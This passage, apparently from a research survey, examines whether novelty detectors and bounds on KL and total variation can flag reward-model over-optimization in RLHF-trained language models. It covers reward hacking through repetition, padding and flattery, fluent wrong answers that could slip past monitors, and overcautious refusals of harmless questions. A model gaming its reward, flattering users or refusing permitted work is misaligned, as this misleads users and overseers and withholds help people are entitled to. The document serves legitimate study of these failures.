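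Zhang and colleagues also tested spam, including some written to get past a filter. On text messages, the ratio from the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.6, below the raw likelihood's 96.0. The researchers attribute the lower score to deliberate misspellings, which are improbable under a base model trained on normal language. On a set of company emails, the ratio did better, scoring 99.1 to the likelihood's 72.1. Fine-tuning the base model on examples of spam raised the ratio's score on the text messages to 100.0, but this requires knowing in advance what kind of text to detect.

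### Scoring summaries and translations

The tests described so far used text that people wrote. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, scored text that a model generated, which is closer to scoring a policy's answers. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarization model, on BBC articles with short summaries, then had it summarize text from other sources. The near sources were other news publishers, and the far ones were Reddit stories, forum threads and chat conversations. "Near" here means a modest change of source and style, not a new meaning within the same style.

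To score a summary, they averaged the network's final-layer features over the summary's tokens and measured the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the reference summaries. They also adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance from the image tests, subtracting the distance to the model's own summaries of general web pages. The table also includes a factual-consistency score from a separate model that judges whether the article supports the summary.

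| Score for the generated summary | CNN and Daily Mail (near) | Newsroom (near) | Reddit (far) | Forums (far) | Chats (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Factual consistency | 44.0 | 46.9 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 74.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.8 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance loses only 3 to 4 points on near sources, while perplexity loses at least 13. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity is worse than chance, because the model gave its summaries of them a higher probability than its summaries of BBC articles.

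Part of the distance score's success may come from summaries that are visibly bad. For CNN and Daily Mail, the relative distance scored 95.8 on the summary but only 82.8 on the article. Ren and colleagues suggest that when the model does badly on an unfamiliar article, it produces repetitive or irrelevant text that looks very different from a normal summary. On CNN articles, for example, it often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". An exploit that reads like a good answer would not give the detector such an obvious difference to pick up.

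Detection was harder in translation. With a model trained to translate English into French, the relative distance for the output scored from 78.6 on one set of news articles to 95.9 on subtitles, but only 35.5 on legal text. Perplexity scored 35.9 on the subtitles. The legal text shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated it well, so failing to flag it did little harm.

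Ren and colleagues then asked whether the scores could identify bad summaries. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four sources: the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail, Reddit, and chats. The researchers compared each score with the ratings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Score | τ, BBC summaries only | τ, all four sources |
|---|---|---|
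| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Factual consistency | 0.337 | 0.381 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity combined with novelty scores for article and summary | 0.235 | 0.422 |

Across all four sources, the novelty score predicts quality well compared with the other single scores. Among BBC summaries alone, it barely predicts quality, with a τ of 0.053, which means that, ignoring ties, it identifies the better of two summaries about 53% of the time. Most of its success therefore comes from recognizing sources on which the model tends to do badly. Factual consistency, by contrast, is below chance at detecting the near sources but is the best predictor of quality among the BBC summaries.

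This is the most relevant result here for subtle exploits, because it separates whether an output looks unfamiliar from whether it is bad. If an exploit resembles an ordinary answer, the BBC-only column is the better guide to how well a detector will do. But the evidence is limited to 100 summaries from one older model, which nobody had trained to exploit a score.

### Scoring answers to questions

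Zhang and colleagues also tested their ratio on answers. They asked MetaMath, a model fine-tuned to solve math problems, questions from other fields. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have them and ended with "The answer is: 30".

With math problems as the reference and general yes-or-no questions as the novel data, scoring the question alone gave an AUROC of 13.0, scoring the answer alone gave 61.4, and scoring the answer given the question gave 75.1. For a model fine-tuned on legal text, the same three scores were 38.7, 88.8 and 13.1, so the best score for the math model was the worst for the legal one. Only the score for the answer alone stayed above chance in all the comparisons reported in detail. A developer without examples of the novel questions could not have known which score to use.

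### Why perplexity misleads

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and bad text can be very predictable, most clearly when it is repetitive. Arora and colleagues tested perplexity on a published set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence ends with "and true is true" repeated five times. Its AUROC was 19.6, so it usually rated these pairs as more ordinary than the unaltered ones. Its AUROC was 4.5 on pairs in which the second sentence repeated the first with one word changed to its opposite. Once a phrase has appeared, a language model assigns a high probability to its repetition. The repeated filler in the medical-test example could get a low perplexity for the same reason, although any reader would reject it.

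An AUROC of 4.5 is still informative, because flagging low perplexity instead of high would raise it to 95.5. But that detector would miss novel text that is improbable, so the developer would have to know which kind of novel text to expect.

A fluent wrong answer can pass because perplexity averages over tokens. With the probabilities assumed earlier, the false "99" in the medical-test answer raises its perplexity by only about 8%, and a harmless rewording could easily have a larger effect.

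Ren and colleagues measured perplexity with the same model that wrote the summaries. This is a further problem because a model that writes by choosing probable words tends to give its own output a high probability, whether or not the output is good. Measuring the perplexity of a policy's answers under the reference model avoids having the policy score its own output, but a stock phrase is likely to be probable under both models.

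A detector can also make the opposite error and flag a good answer because its wording is unusual. Suppose one reply to the medical-test question is "About one in eleven. Most people with that result are healthy people the test got wrong." Another reply opens with praise and confirms the user's mistake in familiar phrases. If the typical token has a probability of 10% in the first reply and 50% in the second, their perplexities are 10 and 2. A perplexity threshold of 5 would flag the correct reply and pass the flattering one.

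### Text that nobody optimized

The novel texts in these tests come mostly from other datasets or from topics that the researchers withheld. They often differ from the reference data in subject, length or vocabulary, which makes them easier to detect. A policy in training usually answers the same kinds of prompt as the reference model, so its answers may differ less in these ways. Training also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Even the generated summaries and translations weren't selected this way, because they came from models that were handling unfamiliar input poorly rather than being optimised for a high score.

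Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) came closer to this situation in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. One of their test sets contained answers from a LLaMA 3 model that had gone through repeated rounds of preference training. They compared a separately trained reward model with an "implicit" reward, which is computed from the ratio of the probability a trained policy gives an answer to the probability its starting model gives it. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer. They also compared policies trained with each kind of reward, but did not test whether a detector could recognize the optimized answers as novel.

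## What mathematics says about detecting small shifts

Benchmarks measure only existing detectors, so they can't rule out a much better one. Probability theory limits how well any detector can perform. That limit is low when reward training barely changes a policy's answers, or when a developer keeps the best of a few candidates. Long training runs change the answers so much that the limit hardly matters. The main problem is then to tell whether an answer is bad, since detecting that it has changed doesn't establish that.

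### The best possible detector

Suppose a detector sees one answer and has to tell whether it came from the policy or from the reference model. The limit on its performance is the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it for any two sources P and Q as:

TV(P, Q) = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

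E can be any set of texts. For example, if 30% of the policy's answers are longer than 500 words and 10% of the reference model's are, TV is at least 0.2. It is exactly 0.2 if the difference is no larger for any other set of texts.

The texts that a detector flags are one such set. At any threshold, therefore, the share of policy answers it flags can exceed the share of reference answers it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the threshold flags 1% of reference answers, no detector can catch more than 21% of policy answers. Averaging this limit over all false-alarm rates gives the bound that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved:

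AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A proof from research on telling AI-written text from human writing applies to any two sources of text. It limits a detector's AUROC based on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. A TV of 0.2 allows an AUROC of at most 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.90 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, point out that the best detector is the likelihood ratio, which is the text's probability under one source divided by its probability under the other. Nobody knows the true probabilities of human writing, so Sadasivan and colleagues could only estimate TV roughly, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups. But a developer who trains a policy can compute the ratio directly, because both models assign a probability to every answer.

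### How far training moves a policy

Developers usually track KL divergence instead of TV. It is the average logarithm of the same ratio over the policy's answers y to a prompt x:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = average of log [policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)]

Two inequalities convert KL into a limit on TV:

Pinsker: TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Bretagnolle–Huber: TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

Pinsker's inequality gives the smaller upper limit when the KL divergence is at most 1.594 nats, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives the smaller one above that, as *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes. The table uses the smaller limit in each case.

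| KL, in nats | TV at most | AUROC at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.930 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.99998 | Almost 100% |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how KL grows as developers optimize against a reward model. The experiments used GPT-3 models and a large "gold" reward model to score quality. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers moved the output distribution by about 6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 moved it by about 10. Reinforcement learning, which updates the policy itself, increased KL far more than best-of-n sampling did for a similar improvement. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

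The bounds therefore put almost no limit on detection in runs like these, since they already permit almost perfect detection at 6 nats. If a detector fails there, the cause is the detector or the features it uses. However, these experiments date from 2022, and most of the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. A short run, or one with a strong penalty, might stay below 1 nat, where the bounds do limit detection.

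A KL of 10 nats over a whole answer, spread evenly across 200 tokens, is 0.05 nats per token. A detector that saw only one token could then reach an AUROC of at most 65%. Each word choice can therefore look almost normal even though the complete answer is, in principle, easy to tell apart from a normal one.

A large KL permits detection but does not guarantee it. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) gives an example in which two sources are identical except that a small share p of one source's draws comes from a much wider bell curve. TV is then at most p, while KL is at least 1/(2√p) − 1.22. At p = 0.002, KL is about 10 nats or more, yet no detector can exceed an AUROC of 50.2%. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) states the condition under which a small TV does guarantee a small KL, which is that no outcome is too improbable. Long answers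 do not meet this condition, because almost any particular text is extremely improbable.

Of every 1,000 answers, a policy might give 998 ordinary ones and two strange ones that the reference model would almost never write. No detector could reliably tell this policy's answers from the reference model's, but a simple one might catch the two strange answers every time. The bounds apply to the policy's answers as a whole, whereas a developer wants to find the exploits among them. Finding them depends more on how often the reference model already produced the same exploit.

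### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling allows an exact limit. Suppose a detector flags a share α of the reference model's answers to a prompt. All n candidates come from the reference model, so the detector can flag the chosen answer only if it would flag at least one candidate. The chance that it would flag none of them is (1 − α)^n. Therefore:

share of chosen answers flagged ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^n

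With a false-alarm rate α of 1% and n at 16, the limit is 14.9%, so a detector must miss at least 85% of the chosen answers, whatever they contain. The limit also holds for averages over many prompts, because the right-hand side rises more and more slowly as α grows.

The same reasoning applies to any type of answer, including exploits. If an exploit fills 30% of best-of-16 outputs, it must already fill at least 1 − 0.7^(1/16) of the reference model's outputs, which is 2.2%, or about one in 45. The reference answers used to fit a novelty detector would therefore include many examples of the exploit, and the detector would classify it as ordinary rather than new.

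| Candidates, n | KL at most, in nats | Chosen answers flagged, at most, when α = 1% | Reference share of an exploit that fills 30% of chosen answers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.9% | 8.5% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 14.9% | 2.2% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47.4% | 0.56% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 99.4% | 0.07% |

This protects exploits less as n grows, and eventually not at all. Yu and colleagues used 512 candidates on the math problems. With that many, an exploit that occurs once in 1,400 reference answers can make up 30% of the chosen answers. A detector could flag every instance and still raise very few false alarms.

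The KL column uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Researchers had often treated this as the exact KL, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit. Their simplest counterexample is a model that gives one of two equally likely answers. The better answer's probability can only rise from 50% to 100%, so KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many candidates the developer draws. The formula is close to exact for long answers, where the model is unlikely to write the same text twice.

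Reinforcement learning has no such strict limit, although KL still provides a weaker one. If one sorts all answers into "exploit" and "other", the KL between the two sets of shares cannot exceed the KL between the full distributions. For an exploit that fills a share q of the policy's answers and a share α of the reference model's, this means:

q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − α)] ≤ KL

If a policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.1 nats, an exploit that appears in 30% of the policy's answers must already appear in at least about 13% of the reference model's. At 1.84 nats, the largest divergence best-of-16 can produce, that minimum falls to 0.03%, although best-of-16 itself would need 2.2%. At 10 nats, the minimum is about one answer in 2 × 10^15. A long training run can therefore teach a policy an exploit that the reference model would almost never write. It does not follow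 that training tends to find such exploits before familiar ones.

### Regressional and extremal errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind it. Two of them, the regressional and extremal effects, arise from selection alone, and novelty detection helps with only one of them.

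A regressional effect occurs because an imperfect score contains noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the score is the true quality plus bell-shaped noise:

score = quality + noise

Picking the highest score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Suppose that quality and noise are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 answers will score about 2.5 points above average, but only 1.25 of those points will be quality. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for this model, in which each extra point of score brings this much extra quality on average:

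variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

In this example, the chosen answer's quality and noise are each about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Roughly one reference answer in ten is that high on either measure, so a novelty detector has no reason to flag the chosen one. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure, but a developer can allow for it by discounting every score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this makes it the easiest Goodhart effect to beat. In the simple model, harder selection never makes answers worse, but it improves them by less than the score implies.

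An extremal effect occurs when selection pushes answers into a region where the score no longer tracks quality. This can happen because the reward model learned a simplified rule that works only for ordinary answers, or because the relationship changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant compare the latter case to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy may then write answers far longer than any in the data.

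This is the case that novelty detection suits, because the feature that misleads the reward model also makes the answer unusual. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to be the main reason quality eventually fell in their experiments, because regressional effects could not produce a fall in the simple model. They acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also explain the fall.

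Among the invented answers to the medical-test question, repeated filler and heavy padding are plausible extremal exploits, while the fluent wrong answer is probably closer to a regressional one. If the reward model cannot distinguish the false "99" from the correct "999", the mistake does not lower the answer's score, and small, incidental differences in wording determine whether it outscores the good answer. Selection for a high score would then allow the mistake without making the answer unusual.

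The case for novelty detection is strongest if over-optimization comes mainly from answers that the training data do not cover. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that it does in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. One of their examples has three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The preference data contain a single comparison, in which the best answer beats the middling one. The reference model gives the worst answer 10% of the time. Because no comparison covers the worst answer, a common method that trains the policy directly on preferences can produce a policy that gives it 50% of the time.

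In this example, the choice of reference data also determines whether a detector would catch the worst answer. A detector built on the preference data would flag it because it never appears there, but one built on the reference model's answers would treat it as ordinary because it makes up one in ten of them. A developer who wants to find where the reward model's scores lack support in its training data should use the preference data, even if the reference model's answers are easier to collect.

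### When large errors are common

The regressional model assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when errors have a long tail, meaning that huge errors are far more common than a bell curve would predict.

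A KL penalty does not solve this problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes one type of worthless answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model scores it 10,000 points above average. Training that raises its frequency to one in 1,000 adds 10 points to the average reward but increases the KL divergence by only 0.013 nats.

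In such a case, the policy as a whole looks almost unchanged, but each exploit is a rare output that a novelty detector might catch. A developer who monitored only the average KL would miss the exploits. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of actual reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so current exploits may not arise this way. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

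### Why novelty is not error

Training is supposed to change a policy's answers, so a detector that recognizes change will also flag improvement. Suppose the reference model answers the medical-test question correctly 20% of the time and a trained policy does so 90% of the time. The TV between them is then at least 0.7. A detector that flags every correct answer separates the two models with an AUROC of 85%, which would be a respectable score on a novelty benchmark.

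Yu and colleagues' reward model still chose mostly correct answers to the math problems after over-optimization set in, so a detector that flagged exactly the chosen answers would have flagged more correct answers than wrong ones.

The likelihood ratio is the best detector of a policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling, Beirami and colleagues derive a formula for each answer's new probability, which depends on where its reward ranks among the reference answers. If no single answer is very likely, the ratio rises with that rank, so the reward is the best detector. A reward threshold that flags 1% of reference answers would catch 14.9% of best-of-16 answers, which is exactly the limit at that false-positive rate. This detector's AUROC is the chance that a chosen answer has a higher reward than a fresh reference answer, which is n/(n + 1), or 94% for 16 candidates.

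The same is true of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For a penalty of strength β, the policy that maximizes the standard training objective is:

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Dividing both sides by the reference probability and taking logarithms gives:

log [policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

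For a given prompt, this ratio ranks answers by reward alone, though a real policy only approximates this optimum. The ideal detector of optimized answers therefore gives its highest scores to the answers with the highest reward, and it cannot separate those that deserve their reward from those that do not. Finding the exploits requires information about quality that the reward does not contain. A practical novelty detector may have such information, for example if its features show which answers the reward model is uncertain about, but this information does not come from the size of the shift.

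KL divergence has the same weakness as a warning sign. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score from best-of-n sampling follows this curve:

gain = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where KL is four times as large. If the peak is at 2 nats, the gain is zero at 8 nats. KL rises both as answers improve and as they later get worse, so a developer can't tell from KL alone which is happening unless they already know where the peak is. The peak also depends on the method, since reinforcement learning uses more KL both to improve answers and to over-optimize them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve, d(a − b·log d), also fits policies trained directly on preferences.

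Some changes to a policy also raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, as Gao and colleagues point out.

### One answer or two thousand

Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the limits on detecting a small shift from a single answer weaken quickly when a detector can examine many answers from the same source. With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, the AUROC for one answer is at most about 60%. But if the answers are independent, the TV between batches of n answers approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of answers needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², so a shift half as large takes about four times as many answers to detect.

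Chakraborty and colleagues were thinking of cases such as a social media account with many posts, any one of which might look human. The argument fits reward training even better, because the developer can draw as many samples from the policy as needed.

For example, suppose that 5% of the reference model's answers open by praising the question, and that 8% of the policy's answers do so after training. This trait barely helps to identify which model wrote a single answer, since a detector that flags it has an AUROC of 51.5%. In 2,000 answers, however, the reference model would produce about 100 with the trait, with a standard deviation of 9.7. The policy would produce about 160, about six standard deviations more, which would almost never happen by chance. If the developer had to estimate the reference rate from another 2,000 answers, the difference would still be nearly four standard deviations.

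The developer has to know which trait to count, because someone who checked 10,000 traits for an excess of three standard deviations would expect about 13 false alarms even if training had changed nothing. Flattery and length are easy to count, but a false figure in the middle of a calculation is much harder because the developer has to check the answers. A developer who can do that easily has little need for a novelty detector.

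A significant excess shows that training has shifted the policy, but it does not identify the bad answers. About 100 of the 160 answers with praise would have appeared without the shift, and the count can't distinguish them from the other 60. Those 60 may not be exploits either, since an answer can praise the question and still get the sum right. The developer can use the count to decide which answers to read first, but someone still has to judge them.

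## Whether over-optimized answers stand out to reward models

Novelty detection could still work well against reward exploits if over-optimized answers look unfamiliar to a reward model. Two groups of researchers have found that they often do. In the compressed internal layer of one reward model, exploits lie far from the reference model's answers. In a separate experiment, over-optimization came with a sharp rise in tokens that the preference data do not support. These results are the best evidence against the pessimistic view. However, the labelled exploits were mostly ones that any reader would notice, and an error that the preference data taught to every reward model may not make an answer look unfamiliar.

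### A reward model with a compressed layer

A standard reward model can learn to rely on traits, such as length, that often accompany preferred answers without making them better. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove such traits with an information bottleneck. This is a layer that keeps as little information about an answer as possible while still predicting which answer the annotator chose. They train the reward model to maximize:

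I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

X is the text of the answers, S is the content of the compressed layer, and Y is the annotator's choice. Mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The objective therefore rewards the layer for predicting the choice and penalizes it for keeping other information.

In practice, a language model reads the prompt and answer and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of 128 or 256 numbers. The reward model draws each number from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and a small network turns the numbers into a reward. Training charges the layer for each number according to how far its bell curve is from a standard one:

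cost = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every answer carries no information and adds no penalty. A number with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of about 2.3 nats. With β set to 0.1, this adds 0.23 to the training loss, so the number is worth keeping only if it reduces the prediction loss by at least that much.

The compressed layer should make small differences easier to detect, because discarding variation unrelated to preference leaves less noise to hide them.

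Compression also made the reward harder to exploit. In simulations that Miao, Zhang and their co-authors ran with a gold reward model, a policy trained on a standard reward model had a falling gold score late in training, while the score it was trained on kept rising. With the compressed layer, both scores kept rising, even when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the preference data.

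### From distance to a share of outliers

In an extended version published in October 2025, Miao and colleagues use the compressed layer to detect novel answers. They pass answers from the fine-tuned model through the layer and calculate the mean and covariance of its outputs. For each answer the policy writes later, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², from that mean.

If the reference answers follow a bell curve in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least as far out is then:

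p = P(χ²_d ≥ D²)

The detector flags an answer if p is below 0.01. The researchers track the share of the policy's answers that it flags, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, and treat a rising share as a sign that exploitation is getting worse.

With 128 dimensions, ordinary answers have an average D² of 128, and the threshold is about 168. An answer that is typical in 127 directions would have to lie about 6.4 standard deviations from the mean in the remaining one to reach the threshold. Compression therefore reduces the problem of small differences getting lost among many directions, but does not remove it.

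The 1% false-alarm rate is also only nominal. Miao and colleagues discard reference answers that lie too far from the mean, because the rest fit a bell curve better. New answers from the same model would include some equally unusual ones, and the test would probably flag many of them. Before the test, they also remap the compressed numbers in a way that preserves local structure and makes exploits easier to distinguish. The threshold depends on how many dimensions remain after this step, and would be 9.2 instead of 168 if only two remained.

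### What the experiments found

Miao and colleagues tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned each one on chatbot conversations and trained reward models on two sets of Anthropic preference data, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They then trained the policies on equal numbers of prompts from the two sets. They measured distances on fifteen sets of prompts for every model, and tracked the outlier share during training on all fifteen sets for Llama 2 and on three for the other models.

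Throughout, answers that GPT-4 labelled as exploits had much larger distances than the policy's other answers and formed a separate group. The other answers stayed close to those of the fine-tuned model.

The policy's acceptable answers apparently do not look new in the compressed layer, so distance there gives some information about quality as well as change.

Whether exploits stand out depends on how distance is measured. In a test with Llama 2, the exploits and the other answers overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, which weights every direction equally. Cosine distance was close to zero for every group. Only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the exploits, which suggests that they differ from the reference answers in directions where those answers vary little.

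The outlier share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In the 2024 experiments, a related measure jumped between training steps 600 and 700. It sorts the policy's answers into clusters and adds up:

Σ_i n_i · d_i

Here n_i is the number of answers in cluster i, and d_i is the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest reference answer. The sum weights each cluster by its size, so it responds much more to a common exploit than to a rare one. Miao and colleagues also note that this kind of monitoring lags behind training and requires the policy to answer a set of test prompts, so it is better suited to checking a training run than to screening individual answers.

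### Penalizing distance

If distance really indicates exploitation, discouraging it should improve the answers. In the extended version, Miao and colleagues tested this by training the policy on a reduced reward:

r(x, y) − c · D(x, y)

D is the Mahalanobis distance, and c sets the strength of the penalty. GPT-4 then compared the penalized policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the same compressed reward model without the penalty. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the penalized policy won and lost. The rest were ties.

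| Model | Helpfulness prompts, won / lost | Harmlessness prompts, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 |
| Llama 3 | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 |
| Mistral | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 |

The penalty clearly helped on the harmlessness prompts, where the researchers had still found some exploits. It helped much less on the helpfulness prompts, where compression alone had removed the visible ones. If subtle exploits remained in those answers, either the penalty did little to reduce them or GPT-4 did not detect the difference.

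The size of the penalty may explain part of this. With 128 dimensions, a typical answer has a distance of about 11.3, and an answer at the 1% threshold has a distance of about 13.0. When c is 0.1, the value that worked best, the answer at the threshold loses only 0.17 more points of reward than the typical one, so the penalty mainly deters answers much further out.

The penalized policies also produced few outliers. This is weak evidence that they produced few exploits, because training directly penalized the distance that the outlier test measures. A better test used the outlier share only to decide when to stop training. Stopping early greatly improved a Llama 2 policy trained on a standard reward model, and the resulting policy also beat one trained with a KL penalty.

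### Which exploits GPT-4 labelled

To decide which answers were exploits, Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of three known patterns:

- severe repetition of similar sentences
- refusal to answer a harmless question out of excessive caution
- extensive content that is irrelevant to the question

All three are easy to see. In one of their examples, a user asks what soil suits a cactus. The answer covers drainage and acidity, then starts explaining how to move a succulent outdoors. In another, a list of Christmas traditions ends by repeating good wishes at length.

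Neither the fluent wrong answer about the medical test nor the flattering answer fits any of these patterns, so GPT-4 would be following its instructions if it labelled both as normal. If both also lay close to the reference answers, they would seem to support the finding that normal answers stay close to them. The experiments show that repetitive, evasive and rambling answers stand out in the compressed layer, but they did not test whether subtle exploits do.

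The evidence for the fall in quality late in training is partly independent of this list. At that stage, policies trained on a standard reward model began to lose more comparisons with the fine-tuned model, based on GPT-4's judgments of which answer people would prefer. But on the AlpacaFarm prompts, the same version of GPT-4 both labelled exploits and compared answers, so it could have missed the same error in both tasks.

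Miao and colleagues show the separation in plots but do not report an AUROC or a miss rate, so their result is hard to compare with the benchmark scores for images and text. The outlier share cannot substitute for either measure, because detectors with very different miss rates can produce almost the same share. For example, if 30% of a policy's answers are exploits, and the detector catches half of them and flags 1% of the other answers, the outlier share is 15.7%. If only 15% are exploits and the detector catches them all, still flagging 1% of the other answers, the share is 15.9%.

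### What compression removes

The clear separation also depends on the compressed layer, so it does not mean that exploits stand out in reward models generally. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to exploits. A developer could still train a compressed reward model purely as a monitor, since the researchers used theirs to examine policies trained on other reward models.

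Compression could even make subtle exploits harder to detect, because the training objective removes information that does not help predict the annotators' choices. If annotators rarely checked the arithmetic in an answer, knowing whether a sum is correct would do little to predict which answer they chose, and training could remove that information from the layer. No distance measured in that layer could then separate the good answer from the fluent wrong one.

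The reward models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, suggest that this risk is real. On its multiple-choice questions, the four compressed reward models picked the true answer between 45% and 55% of the time, slightly better than the standard reward models' 41% to 54%. The compressed models still preferred a false answer about half the time, so the numbers that determine their rewards often don't lead them to the true answer.

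Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to trust the distance, but it has the same blind spot. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features h(y), with unknown weights θ. The preference data determine the weights well in directions where answers vary a lot and poorly in directions where they vary little. The lowest reward consistent with the data is then:

θ̂ᵀh(y) − √B · √(h(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(y))

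Here θ̂ is the estimate of the weights, B sets how far the true weights could plausibly be from it, and Σ is the covariance of the reference answers' features. When the features are centred on zero, the amount subtracted is a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. Penalizing distance is therefore a form of pessimism, because it lowers the estimated reward most where the data leave it most uncertain.

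The argument assumes that the features contain everything that matters to the true reward, so an answer that is bad for a reason missing from the features gets no extra penalty. The derivation also assumes that the preference data came from the fine-tuned model, but the main experiments used Anthropic's data, whose answers came from elsewhere. An answer could therefore be familiar to the fine-tuned model without being covered by the preference data.

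### Tokens that the preference data do not support

Dai and colleagues used a gold reward model, so over-optimization appears as a falling gold score and they did not need a list of exploits. They trained the gold model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 57,000 preference pairs. They then used it to relabel 30,000 pairs, on which they trained smaller reward models with between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca.

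Dai and colleagues' detector works on single tokens. They kept the language model's word-predicting output in the reward model and trained the network to predict both the reward and the next token in the preference data. This barely affected the accuracy of the reward.

During reinforcement learning, they use these predictions to change Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the policy adds token a to the text s. The target for this estimate becomes:

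r(s, a) + γ · (average Q for the next token), if the preference data support a

r_min / (1 − γ), if they do not

Here, r_min is the lowest possible reward for one step, and γ is a discount factor below 1. An unsupported token therefore gets the lowest value that any continuation could have, and the policy learns to avoid it. The rule for supported tokens does not change. By contrast, Miao and colleagues' distance penalty lowers the reward of every answer to some extent, even familiar ones.

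With the usual methods, the number of unsupported tokens per answer rose sharply as over-optimization set in. With the new method, the number stayed low and the gold score kept rising for all three sizes of reward model. The policy could also reach a higher KL divergence from its starting point than a KL penalty allowed before over-optimization began.

This is good evidence that unfamiliar answers cause much of the over-optimization in such experiments. The decline largely disappeared when Dai and colleagues discouraged unfamiliar tokens, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. The comparison with the KL penalty also suggests that over-optimization depends on whether the reward model's training data cover an answer, not on how far the policy has moved.

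The evidence is less informative about subtle errors. The gold model is itself a network trained on preference data, so it too may give a fluent mistake a high score. Dai and colleagues note that their method assumes a well-trained reward model and does not address preferences that the model learned wrongly. They also note that real human preferences vary more than a gold model's.

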